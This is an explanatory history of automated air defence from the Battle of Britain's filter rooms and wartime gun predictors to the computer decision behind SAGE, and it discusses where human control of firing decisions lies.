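# Early Automated Air Defence and the Origins of Algorithmic Decision-Making in War

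## What is an automated air defence system, and which decisions does it take?

An air defence system is the set of sensors, people, communications and weapons that an armed force uses to find and stop hostile aircraft and missiles. In an automated system, machines do part of this work. They pick aircraft out of radar echoes, predict where each one is heading, propose or choose a weapon, and steer it to the target. Armed forces began to build such machines in large numbers during the Second World War. The largest early system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), was a network of computers that ran North American air defence from 1958 to 1983. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that at least 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind.

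Air defence involves many separate decisions between the first radar echo and the explosion, and designers have divided them between people and machines in very different ways. People tend to call a whole system automated or not, which obscures this division, but the "semi-automatic" in SAGE's name reflects it.

### The chain of tasks

To shoot down a bomber, a defender has to complete a series of tasks in order. *Systems of Systems* (Mattes, 2019) lists fifteen steps for a modern system, grouped under air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. Merging the most similar ones leaves seven: detect, track, identify, evaluate the threat, assign a weapon, guide it, and assess the result.

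A person or a rule has to decide whether each radar echo is an aircraft, because hills, buildings, rain and migrating birds also return echoes, and the receiver adds electrical noise. *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection* (Clark, 2000) describes a rule of the kind that American engineers used in the early 1950s. As the radar beam sweeps past a point in the sky, a counter records how many of sixteen successive pulses came back stronger than a set threshold. If eight or more did, the rule reports an aircraft. If a real aircraft crosses the threshold on 62.5 per cent of pulses, the rule detects it nine times in ten. If noise crosses it on 8 per cent of pulses, the rule raises a false alarm about once in 100,000 tries, or less than one false target per sweep.

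When there was too much radar noise, false targets could far outnumber real ones and overload the telephone line and the computer it fed. Engineers sometimes protected the computer by blanking out the noisy area, which left no radar coverage there. Every detection rule involves a trade-off between reporting false targets and missing real bombers.

A miss at this stage is the worst kind because nobody at later stages has anything to decide. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a US outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. An Army inquiry concluded that the drone had evaded the defences, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reported that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded.

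Tracking joins successive detections into a record of one moving object, with its position, speed and heading. The system must decide which echo belongs to which record. Mattes gives the case of three tracks flying close together, which may be three aircraft or one aircraft that the system has recorded three times. If the system mistakes one bomber for three, the defender sends three weapons after it, and if it mistakes three bombers for one, two fly on with nobody assigned to them.

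The next step is to identify the track as friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. Radar alone cannot settle this, so defenders also use other evidence, such as filed flight plans or a coded radio reply from equipment on board (identification, friend or foe, or IFF). *Searching the Skies* (Winkler and Webster, 1997) recounts that from 1950 the US Air Force used radio to question unknown aircraft approaching North America and, if that failed, sent up a fighter to look at them.

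Mistakes at this step can kill people, whether defenders fail to recognise an enemy or fire on friendly aircraft. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii detected and reported the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor, but those who received the report misread it and did nothing. The morning after the drone strike at Port Shuaiba, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to mistaken fire by Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed to a piloted Kuwaiti fighter, so the incident should not be classed as a computer error.

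A commander can reduce either kind of identification error by accepting more of the other. An order to fire on any aircraft not identified as friendly will stop more attackers, but it will also kill more friendly crews and airline passengers. Improving the later tasks does not correct a misidentification, and better guidance makes the system more likely to shoot down an aircraft wrongly labelled hostile.

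Threat evaluation ranks hostile tracks by the danger they pose, usually from their speed, their course and what lies in their path. If the ranking is wrong, the defender can fire missiles at a decoy while the bomber behind it closes in. Weapon assignment matches each threat to a fighter, gun or missile that can reach it in time, and prevents several weapons from chasing one target while others get through. Permission to fire is another decision, which Mattes lists as a separate step, "engagement authority", after the choice of weapon. Most arguments about human control concern this step.

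Guidance brings the weapon and the target to the same place at the same moment. An aircraft at 600 mph covers 880 feet every second, so a gunner whose shell takes ten seconds to arrive must aim more than a mile and a half ahead of it. An error wastes the shot, and the defender may not have time for another. Last, somebody must assess the result and decide whether to fire again. If the defender mistakenly counts a bomber as destroyed, it flies on unopposed, but firing a second missile at falling wreckage leaves one fewer for the next attacker.

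### Automation, algorithms and the loop

Automation means that a machine carries out a task by rules fixed in advance, without a person performing each step. An algorithm is the set of rules itself, a finite list of unambiguous steps that turns an input into an output. The eight-in-sixteen rule for radar pulses is an algorithm. Algorithms do not require computers, since a clerk who plots aircraft on a map by a fixed procedure is also following one.

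Bode and Watts separate automated functions, which run through a fixed sequence of actions, from autonomous ones, in which the machine chooses among several courses of action based on its sensor data. They concede that this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. An air defence computer that ranks targets by their speed and course follows a fixed program and also responds to its sensors, so it fits either description. Public debate is even less precise, and the online journal Just Security observed in July 2026 that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

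The more useful terms describe what the person does. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, it selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has switched it on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US policy uses similar categories, which depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. Even a crude machine can therefore leave people out of the loop.

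If the operator hesitates, faints or cannot make sense of the screen, a weapon with a human "in the loop" does not fire, while one with a human "on the loop" does. In a real engagement, the difference in the operator's control can be small. If a machine has chosen the target and the operator has ten seconds to press a button, the operator has the same limited information and the same time to check it whether the button means "fire" or "stop". Bode and Watts make this point about approval at machine speed, which they think can be reduced to a time-limited veto. Perhaps for that reason, they use the terms inconsistently. In a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they count a machine that selects a target and waits for approval as "on the loop", but in describing a firing sequence they call required approval "in the loop".

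The same equipment can also move from one category to another when its crew switches modes. Many air defence systems have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system detects and fires within limits that people set beforehand. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles, has an automatic mode of this kind. Determining who is in control therefore requires knowing how the crew is running the system at the time, as well as reading its operating manual.

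Automation also has to be described task by task. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars that the United States built across the Arctic in the 1950s, automated only detection. Clark explains that the radar sounded an alarm when an aircraft entered the zone, and an operator then came to the display and judged whether it was a threat. With the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight of the Second World War, a gunner found the aircraft and followed it by hand, and the sight calculated how far ahead to aim. Both can reasonably be called automated air defence equipment, but they automated different tasks, and neither decided whether to fire.

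### Why time favoured machines

The usual explanation for this automation is the speed of aircraft, and simple arithmetic supports it. The warning time is the distance at which radar first detects an aircraft divided by the aircraft's speed. A jet flying at 600 mph therefore gives less than half the warning of a propeller-driven bomber flying at 225 mph, if radar detects both at the same distance.

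| Distance at first detection | Warning at 225 mph | Warning at 600 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 53 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 110 miles | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 30 miles | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 miles | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The distances are realistic. Clark reports that the main radar in the first American test network of the 1950s had a nominal range of 200 miles against a high-flying bomber, and that the small radars filling the gaps beneath its beam reached 32 miles. Those gaps exist because the earth's curvature hides low aircraft below the horizon. *Long-Range Aircraft Warning Sets*, an American radar handbook, gives ranges for the SCR-270-D, a mobile Army set. It could detect a single bomber flying at 25,000 feet from 110 miles away, but one at 1,000 feet from only 20 miles. The distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height, and the handbook's figures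 roughly follow that rule, with 25 times the height giving five and a half times the range. A pilot could therefore take away most of the defender's warning by flying low, without needing a faster aircraft.

Before radar, armies listened for aircraft engines through large horns. The wartime account *Radar* called the warning this gave "quite inadequate" once aircraft approached half or two-thirds of the speed of sound.

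The defender also cannot use all of the warning time, because fighters have to take off and climb. Until they are on their way, every minute that people spend telephoning, plotting and conferring brings the attacker closer. A five-minute delay in passing on a report makes a plot 19 miles out of date against a bomber flying at 225 mph, and 50 miles out of date against a jet flying at 600 mph. In nationwide exercises in 1951, the US Air Force tested a network of about 210,000 volunteer lookouts at 8,000 posts, who sent their sightings through 26 filter centres. Winkler and Webster called the time that reports took to reach the fighter controllers "unimpressive".

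Large raids leave even less time for each decision. A controller who needs one minute per decision can barely deal with twenty jets first detected at 200 miles, and only if nothing else happens. If the jets are first detected at 30 miles, the same controller can deal with three. In 2012 the US Department of Defense addressed both short warning and large numbers in its policy, which allowed weapons under human supervision to select and engage targets, other than people, in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

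Automation was a response to shortage of time at busy sites, but it also saved labour at quiet ones. The Arctic radars got automatic alarms even though they existed to provide hours of warning. Clark attributes this to light air traffic and the cost of keeping people in remote stations. With an alarm to call them, operators could do other jobs around the site instead of watching an almost empty screen.

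### Dates from 1940 to 2026

Winkler and Webster cover the American radar programmes, Bode and Watts the airliners and the Patriot losses, and Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, the friendly-fire cases since 1991. In order of date, the main systems and events are these:

- 1940: British radar stations and plotting rooms direct fighters in the Battle of Britain.
- 1941: US Army radar detects the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, to no effect.
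- 1949: President Truman announces that the Soviet Union has tested an atomic bomb.
- 1951: The Massachusetts Institute of Technology starts Project Lincoln, from which SAGE grows.
- 1957: The Soviet satellite Sputnik prompts a rush to build missile-warning radars.
- 1958: SAGE begins operation.
- 1967: Missile boats sink the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, and navies look for faster defences.
- 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union sign a treaty limiting missile defences.
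- Late 1970s: The US Navy accepts Phalanx.
- 1983: SAGE shuts down.
- 1988: The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shoots down Iran Air Flight 655.
- 1991: US Patriot missile batteries fire at Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War.
- 2003: Patriot batteries shoot down a British and an American jet during the invasion of Iraq.
- 2012: The US Department of Defense issues its directive on autonomy in weapons.
- 2014: A surface-to-air missile destroys Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine.
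- 2020: Iranian air defences shoot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752.
- 2024: The US Navy shoots down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea.
- March 2026: Kuwaiti forces shoot down three American F-15Es by mistake.
- June 2026: A presidential memorandum orders an update of the 2012 directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.
- December 2026: A US aircraft downs an American F-16, as Phillips reported in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (2026).

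## How did the Second World War make air defence a matter of calculation?

During the Second World War, air defence came to depend on two kinds of calculation. Britain had to combine many conflicting reports into one map so that its fighters could intercept bombers, and it did this with clerks, telephones and coloured counters. Gunners had to know how far ahead of a bomber to aim, and engineers built computing machines to work that out.

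### The filter room

Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding led the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command from 1936 to 1940, and its control organisation is now called the Dowding system. In *The Battle of Britain*, his official despatch on the fighting of 1940, Dowding (1946) described the system's sensors. A chain of large radar stations, about 30 miles apart, detected aircraft at an average of about 80 miles but missed anything below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations detected low aircraft within about 30 miles but could not measure their height reliably. Both kinds covered the approaches over the sea. Once a raid crossed the coast, only the Observer Corps could follow it, and its members had to track aircraft by sound at night or when the raid was above cloud.

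A radar operator converted each echo into a map reference of one letter and four digits and telephoned it to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, on the edge of London. A plotter there put a counter on that square kilometre of a large table map. Neighbouring stations often placed the same aircraft in different spots, so the counters for one formation were scattered. An officer called a filterer judged which counters belonged together, gave the formation a track number, and had the track telephoned to the operations rooms. Plotters in those rooms used counters in three colours, changing colour every five minutes, and removed each counter after fifteen minutes so that nobody would act on an old position.

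Many of the plotters came from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. *raf ground radar early warning* describes a later filter room where each plotter had a permanent telephone line to one radar station. The work was nicknamed "mad ludo", after the board game, according to Cobseo, a confederation of British service charities.

Dowding thought that telling friendly formations from hostile ones was the filter room's hardest and most important task. Officers from the bomber and coastal forces sat there with details of friendly flights. During 1940 the RAF also fitted its aircraft with an early form of IFF (identification friend or foe), which altered their radar echo in a recognisable way.

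Dowding thought it impossible to direct the fighting itself from headquarters, so the system split decisions between three levels. Headquarters identified each raid and, in doubtful cases, decided which regional Group should deal with it. The Group commander chose a Sector to meet the raid and set the number of fighters. The Sector commander picked the units and steered them to the enemy.

The Sector also had to know where its own fighters were in order to steer them. Selected aircraft automatically sent out a radio signal for 15 seconds in every minute, and two or three ground stations took bearings on it. The controller then needed a course that would bring the fighters and bombers together. In trials at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936, staff had at first worked out this course with trigonometry and calculating machines, until the officer in charge lost patience and successfully judged it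 by eye.

The scientist Henry Tizard then offered a rule simple enough to use at a glance. A controller pictured a line from the fighters to the bombers, judged the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle from their own end of the line. The two courses form the equal sides of an isosceles triangle, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach its tip together. If they start 60 miles apart and the angle is 40 degrees, each side is 39 miles long, which takes about ten minutes to fly at 240 mph. By the end of 1936, more than nine in ten attempted interceptions succeeded when the bombers flew at a known, constant height. The success rate fell to about six in ten when the bombers changed height or the fighters arrived below them.

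The map was always somewhat out of date, though accounts differ on how much this mattered. A contributor to the forum thread *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain* cites official reports of delays of up to four minutes from central filtering, and calls their effect disastrous. A raid flying at 175 mph would move nearly 12 miles in that time, and the contributor says a good pilot could see other aircraft no more than about three miles away. A forum post is weak evidence, and a controller who knew the delay could allow for it as long as the raid flew straight. Dowding reported interceptions on "a good percentage of occasions by day", but admitted the method was too inaccurate to catch unlit bombers at night.

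Radar was worse at estimating a formation's size than its position. Dowding wrote that the size estimates were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent, so a Group commander could not be sure how many fighters to send. The filter room was also a bottleneck, and at times its staff had to ask radar stations to stop reporting. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System* states that observers inland could not start a new track, only continue one that the filter room had already recognised. Critics wanted to move filtering out to the Groups. Dowding resisted, but according to a later despatch in *The London Gazette*, Fighter Command began moving it at the end of 1940.

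*Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success*, a study of the battle, attributes the British victory to good management of a "well-constrained problem". The failure at night supports that view, because the same staff and telephones had little success when pilots could not find the enemy by eye.

### Opana Point, 7 December 1941

The US Army in Hawaii also had radar, telephones and a plotting table. Its handling of the report from the Opana Point station shows how much the British result depended on staff and procedure.

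On the Sunday morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, a radar station was due to close at seven, but its two operators kept the set running for practice because the truck taking them to breakfast was late. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army* describes an echo that appeared at about 7:02, at 136 miles. It was the largest that Lockard, one of the operators, had ever seen, and he first suspected a fault in the equipment. When the two men telephoned the information center, the switchboard operator told them that nobody was there, then left his post, against regulations, and found an officer. Lockard insisted on speaking to the officer and gave him the direction, distance and apparent size of the formation.

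The officer was Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, he recalled answering, "Well, don't worry about it." The plotters had gone to breakfast at seven, and no controller was on duty. Tyler had seen the plotting board in operation once before and told the commission that he "did not know what my duties were". He thought the aircraft might be American bombers due from the mainland, or Navy aircraft, whose movements the Navy usually kept secret from the Army. The first bombs fell shortly before eight.

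Tyler's guess was wrong, but he had no way to check it. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* quotes his later explanation that the center had "no identification people on staff yet". In Britain, a liaison officer with a list of friendly flights would have been in the same room.

A correct judgement might have saved lives on the ships and at the airfields by giving crews about half an hour to man their guns. It probably would not have put many fighters in the air, because the Army's fighters were on four hours' notice, according to a Honolulu Star-Advertiser report that draws on a book by Thurston Clarke.

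### Aiming ahead of the aircraft

A fighter pilot could correct an error of a few miles in the controller's directions by looking for the target. Gunners could not steer a shell after firing it, so they had to work out beforehand where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived, to within tens of metres.

If a shell needs 10 seconds to reach an aircraft flying at 250 mph, or 112 metres per second, the aircraft covers 1,120 metres in that time, so the gunners have to aim that far ahead of it. The 10 seconds is only a first guess, because the shell's flight time depends on where it will meet the aircraft. If the shell would take 10.4 seconds to reach the first aiming point, the gunners must aim 1,165 metres ahead, which changes the flight time again. After the calculation is repeated a few times, the answer barely changes.

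If the pilot begins a 1 g turn at the moment of firing, with the wings banked at 45 degrees, the aircraft accelerates sideways at 9.8 metres per second squared. The distance it moves off its old line is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so a shell that takes 10 seconds to arrive misses by ½ × 9.8 × 10², or 490 metres. (The aircraft's true curved path gives a miss of about 480 metres, so the formula is close enough.) If the shell arrives in 5 seconds, the miss is only about 120 metres.

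Even an aircraft that flies straight is hard to hit, because small errors in measuring its position can cause large errors in predicting where it will be. If two position readings taken one second apart are each 5 metres out, in opposite directions, the calculated speed is off by 10 metres per second, and the shell misses by 100 metres after a 10-second flight. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces the miss to 10 metres. But the longer the period over which a machine averages the speed, the later it responds when the pilot turns.

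Anti-aircraft gunners used machines to calculate how far ahead of an aircraft to aim. The British called them predictors, and the Americans called them directors. The Kerrison predictor was a box of gears that the British Army used with the 40 mm Bofors gun. Operators turned handwheels to keep telescopes on the aircraft, and how fast they turned the wheels gave the aircraft's angular speed. The gears multiplied that speed by the shell's flight time. If the aircraft crossed the sky at 6 degrees per second and the shell needed 2 seconds to reach it, the gun had to point 12 degrees ahead. Motors aimed the gun while the crew loaded it. The operators still had to see the aircraft, and someone had to supply its range.

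Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, built the M-9 for heavy guns, replacing the gears with electrical circuits. The Computer History Museum's *M9 Gun Director demonstration at Bell Labs* credits the design to the engineer David Parkinson, who conceived it in a dream. The M-9 was an analogue computer that represented each quantity as a voltage, unlike the digital machine that the US Air Force chose after the war. It converted the aircraft's range and angles into positions on three straight axes, calculated the speed along each, and multiplied by the shell's flight time. A feedback circuit corrected the flight time until it matched the predicted meeting point. The computer then sent the guns their bearing and elevation.

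The SCR-584 radar supplied the measurements, day or night. Once an operator had pointed it at a target, it tracked the target automatically. Its dish swept a narrow beam in a small circle around the target's direction. If the dish pointed slightly to one side, the echo grew and faded as the beam went round, and motors turned the dish until the echo was steady.

Heavy shells also had to burst at the right moment. Their time fuzes set them off after a preset number of seconds, and for a shell moving at 400 metres per second, an error of a tenth of a second shifted the burst by 40 metres. The proximity fuze, which an American team developed during the war, was a small radio set in the nose of the shell. It sent out a signal and set off the charge when the reflection from an aircraft became strong enough. Gunners no longer had to time the burst, but they still had to aim accurately enough for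 the shell to pass near the aircraft.

### The guns against the V-1

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with an explosive warhead, and its autopilot kept it on a nearly straight course at a steady height. It was faster than most bombers, but it flew as the predictors' designers had assumed a target would, without turning to avoid shells.

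The encyclopedia article *SCR 584 radar* reports that in their first week along the south-east coast of England, the guns destroyed 17 per cent of the V-1 flying bombs that entered their belt. By 23 August they were destroying 60 per cent, and over the final week of August they averaged 74 per cent, with a best day of 82 per cent. The number of shells fired for each V-1 destroyed fell from 2,500 to 100. If those figures cover the same weeks, the guns fired about 425 shells at each incoming bomb at first and only 74 by the end.

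Fighters also did much of the work. The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101* credits Allied pilots with 1,951 V-1s over the whole campaign.

The radar, the director and the fuze all reached the gun sites in numbers during the same summer, so it is hard to separate their contributions to the guns' success. The guns had also just moved to the coast, where crews could fire freely, and the crews were getting more practice every day. The two accounts also disagree about when the early rate of one bomb in six applied. The National Interest puts it before the new radars and fuzes came into use, whereas the encyclopedia article puts it in the first week on the coast, after deliveries had begun. If the encyclopedia article is right, part of the later rise must have come from installing the equipment and learning to use it.

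An earlier action provides some evidence of how the radar and director performed without the fuze. Wikipedia's *M9 gun director* reports that on 24 February 1944 four American guns fired on twelve German Ju 88 bombers and shot down five. Allied commanders did not yet allow proximity fuzes over land, for fear that the Germans would recover one that had failed to explode. A single evening is weak evidence for a general estimate. If the fuze made each shell five times as likely to destroy a V-1, the radar, the director, the new sites and practice would together account for the remaining factor of five in the 25-fold fall in shells per kill. Totals for the whole belt cannot confirm or refute this split.

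### Wiener's predictor

The M-9 predicted that an aircraft would carry on as it was going, but Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to predict what a pilot under fire would do next. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts that Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in September 1940 to offer his services, and spent the next few years on the problem.

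Wiener reasoned that evasive flying is irregular but not completely random. An aircraft has inertia and its pilot has habits, so a swerve at one moment helps predict the aircraft's position a moment later. Wiener worked out how to weight all the past readings of a track to minimise the average squared error of the forecast. The weights depend on correlations, which measure how closely the aircraft's movements at one time match its movements at another.

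A simplified case shows the strength and weakness of this kind of forecast. Let *d* be the aircraft's present distance from its average path, σ the typical size of such departures, and ρ the correlation between the departure now and the departure when the shell arrives. The best forecast of the later departure from *d* alone is ρ × *d*, with a typical error of σ√(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.9, as it might be one second ahead, the error is 44 per cent of σ. If ρ has dropped to 0.3 ten seconds ahead, the error is 95 per cent of σ, so the forecast barely helps the gunner.

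Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow ran into this difficulty with a laboratory model they built. In 1942 Warren Weaver, who oversaw the government's research on fire control, watched it predict an operator's erratic movements one second ahead. He wrote in a diary that it was a miracle, though perhaps a useless one. Heavy guns needed predictions ten or twenty seconds ahead. The method also required statistics on how real pilots flew under fire, and Wiener had very few recorded tracks. On those tracks it did only slightly better than a simpler predictor from Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs. No gun battery ever used Wiener's method, but engineers took up its mathematics after the war to separate signals from noise.

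The work also changed how Wiener thought about people. A pilot in a sluggish aircraft keeps comparing its actual course with the intended one and correcting the difference, and a gunner following that aircraft does the same. Engineers already called a machine that works this way a servomechanism. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in 1943 that purposeful behaviour in both animals and machines depends on such feedback. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) developed this idea into a general science of control and communication.

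### Was the enemy a machine?

Peter Galison's 1994 article *The Ontology of the Enemy* offers a darker reading of this history. In the account of Galison, a historian of science, wartime Americans pictured their enemy in several ways. Racist propaganda portrayed the Japanese as less than human, and bomber crews saw German cities as distant, anonymous targets. Wiener's enemy was a cool and capable opponent so closely joined to his aircraft that a mathematician could treat pilot and machine as one servomechanism. Wiener then applied the same description to the Allied gunner and eventually to human beings in general. A passage that a reader copied onto the annotation site Hypothesis describes the result as a world of "opposing but fundamentally like forces". Galison argued that the cultural meaning of cybernetics is inseparable from this origin in combat.

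That last claim is the most open to dispute. Engineers had used feedback in ship steering and telephone amplifiers well before 1940, so cybernetics had peaceful origins too. An idea can also lose its original associations. A doctor who uses feedback to explain a patient's tremor need not be thinking of a bomber pilot. Galison can reply, correctly, that Wiener himself came to the general theory through his work on the pilot and the gunner, but that doesn't settle what the theory later meant to others.

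Wiener's convictions also fit the reading poorly. N. Katherine Hayles, in a chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list, agrees with Galison that Wiener used cybernetics to build better killing machines. But she finds a constant tension between that work and his belief in individual freedom, and notes that he refused to do military research after the war. The NEXT's *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener imagined two devils that a scientist might face, a Manichaean devil who is a cunning opponent and an Augustinian devil that is only the absence of order. Wiener thought that science contends with the Augustinian one.

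The predictor's mathematics also fits the Augustinian devil. It treated evasive flying as a random process whose statistics stay the same over time, much as an engineer treats noise on a telephone line. A cunning pilot who understood the predictor could have defeated it by changing his habits, which Wiener's equations did not allow for.

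## Why did the US Air Force build its air defence around a computer?

In 1949 North American air defence still worked much as Fighter Command had in 1940. Radar operators read out positions over the telephone, and plotters marked them by hand. By 1953 the US Air Force had committed itself to digital computers, which until then had mostly done scientific calculations. The Soviet atomic bomb, which is the usual explanation, accounts for the funding better than for the choice of computers.

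### The Valley committee

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before American intelligence expected it. Until then, air defences had aimed to shoot down about one attacker in ten (Rozee, 2015, *The Air Force Goes Digital*). An air force that loses a tenth of its bombers on every raid has only about a third of them left after ten raids, so that loss rate could wear down a bombing campaign that used ordinary explosives. But an attacker with atomic bombs might need only one raid. The radar engineer Louis Ridenour had argued in 1946 that even if defenders destroyed nine bombers in ten, the rest could wipe out whole cities.

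In November 1949 a colleague warned George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the country's radar stations were in disarray. Valley sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and wrote to its chairman. The Air Force's leaders were also asking the board for help then, and within weeks Valley was running an air defence committee that met every Friday. Its members considered some odd proposals. Ridenour suggested placing microphones all over the country, and another member looked into having pilots ram enemy wings with the tails of their own aircraft.

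The committee concluded that bombers could slip under the existing radars by flying low, and that the remedy was a large number of small radars. Because area grows with the square of the radius, covering the circle of one 200-mile main radar takes at least 39 of the 32-mile gap-filling radars, and more in practice because their circles have to overlap. If each of the 39 detects ten aircraft and turns four times a minute, they produce 1,560 position reports a minute. A plotter who needs five seconds per report can handle twelve a minute, so the job would take 130 plotters, who would also have to notice when two radars were reporting the same aircraft. Valley proposed sending the radar signals over telephone lines to a central computer that would work out the aircraft's positions.

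### A flight simulator without a sponsor

Valley had no computer fast enough, but one was under construction on his own campus. The machine, called Whirlwind, had begun in 1944 as a Navy contract for an analogue computer to train pilots. Existing simulators each imitated one type of aircraft, and the Navy wanted one that could imitate many. By 1946 the project's leader, Jay Forrester, had decided to build a digital computer instead. A digital computer stores numbers as digits and follows a list of instructions, so its users can give it a new task by changing the instructions, without rewiring it.

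Whirlwind was a real-time computer, one that must answer within the time set by outside events, because a simulator has to respond while the pilot is moving the controls. Most early digital computers ran calculations in batches, and it rarely mattered if an answer came an hour late. An air defence computer had to finish processing one set of radar reports before the next arrived, about fifteen seconds later.

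Whirlwind was also very expensive. For fiscal year 1949, MIT asked the Office of Naval Research for $1.5 million, almost 80 per cent of the office's mathematics budget. By March 1950 the Navy had cut Forrester's budget for the following year to $250,000. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes the project's early history as a continuing search for military patrons. In September 1948, almost a year before the Soviet test, Forrester was circulating papers on other military uses for the machine.

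Late in January 1950 a colleague, Jerome Wiesner, introduced Valley to Forrester over lunch. Valley had heard that Whirlwind was badly designed and cost too much, but he inspected it and was satisfied. He arranged for the Air Force to pay part of the computer's costs for a year.

By September 1950 Forrester's team could feed radar data into Whirlwind, process it and show the result on a screen. Over the following months engineers connected the computer to a wartime radar at Bedford, Massachusetts, through a commercial telephone line. In Volmar's account, because of faulty equipment and bad weather, they proved little more than that a computer could take in radar signals as data. They had not established whether the data was good enough, or whether Whirlwind could process it fast enough, to run a real defence.

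### Project Charles and Lincoln Laboratory

The Air Force now wanted MIT to set up a permanent air defence laboratory. MIT's president, James Killian, hesitated because the university would have to hire researchers who did no teaching and would depend on military money that might stop. He asked for a broader study first, which became Project Charles. It brought together 28 scientists and engineers from February 1951 under the physicist F. Wheeler Loomis.

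Their August 1951 report was cautious about air defence as a whole but hopeful about computers. McMullen, in *The Birth of SAGE*, an official Air Defense Command history, quotes Loomis's admission that the group could not point to "any new invention, comparable with radar" that would solve the problem. Radar's remaining weaknesses, he wrote, were poor coverage at low altitude and an inability to identify aircraft. A computer could help improve low-altitude coverage by combining reports from many small radars, but identification would still depend on evidence from sources other than radar.

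Project Charles was not an independent review of Valley's idea, because Valley chaired the panel on long-term improvements and several members of his old committee joined him. Forrester also took part. An MIT administrator later said that the study had "blessed" the earlier proposal. The Air Force still accepted the findings, and MIT founded what became Lincoln Laboratory to carry them out. By mid-1952 the laboratory had 1,300 staff and an annual budget of $15 million.

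### What the doubters objected to

Many Air Force officers thought any large spending on air defence was a mistake. In the summer of 1952, about thirty scientists meeting at Lincoln estimated that existing and planned defences would destroy at most 20 per cent of attacking bombers, and that a concentrated effort could raise this to between 60 and 70 per cent. Against 100 bombers, that would cut the number getting through from 80 to between 30 and 40. Supporters believed this would save dozens of cities, but sceptics could reply that three or four times as many bombers would still get through as the ten in Ridenour's example, and that the improvement would cost billions of dollars.

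Brigadier General John Gerhart complained of spending billions on "defense gadgetry" at the expense of the bomber force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, told a congressional committee in March 1953 that a defence able to stop 25 per cent of attackers would be highly capable. He cited a wartime commander's view that steady losses of 4 per cent would have broken his bomber crews' morale, and said that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. These comparisons are poor because those crews had to fly repeatedly, while an atomic attack might need only one flight. Vandenberg's better argument was that American bombers could destroy Soviet ones on their airfields, though this would work only against aircraft that had not yet taken off.

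Other officers wanted a better air defence but distrusted the computer. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who led Air Defense Command, accepted the scientists' aims but thought their automated system was too far off. In October 1952 he recommended that they redirect it towards defence against ballistic missiles, and that the Air Force buy a simpler system that could defend against bombers by 1955. His headquarters had little information about Lincoln's progress, because MIT dealt mainly with senior officials in Washington.

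Any officers who had worked with computers had used analogue ones, in bombsights and gun directors, and many engineers in the aircraft industry doubted that digital machines were reliable enough. Some officers also disliked the idea of a machine directing pilots. Lincoln's design would also change the chain of command by putting control of the air battle in fewer than ten centres for the whole country, while the alternative that Chidlaw preferred left it with about 25.

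### Michigan's alternative

Chidlaw chose the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS), which engineers at the University of Michigan's Willow Run Research Center proposed in September 1952. They based it on the Comprehensive Display System, which the British Royal Navy had developed. In the British system, an operator watching a radar screen marked an aircraft with a trackball or joystick, and the machine stored the aircraft's position as a pair of voltages. Circuits then moved the stored position along from one radar sweep to the next. If the aircraft turned sharply or disappeared into clutter, the operator had to mark it again. Experiments suggested that one operator could handle about ten tracks.

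The Michigan engineers wanted to store the tracks digitally and send them between sites automatically. Each direction center would hold about 100 tracks of its own, and a control center above it would collect up to 500. Every site in a region would have the same information within 15 seconds. At the time, people read tracks to one another over the telephone, which experience had shown to be the largest source of errors and delays. ADIS would have automated this exchange, but people would still have picked aircraft out of the radar picture, identified them and assigned weapons. Analogue circuits would have helped to calculate interception courses.

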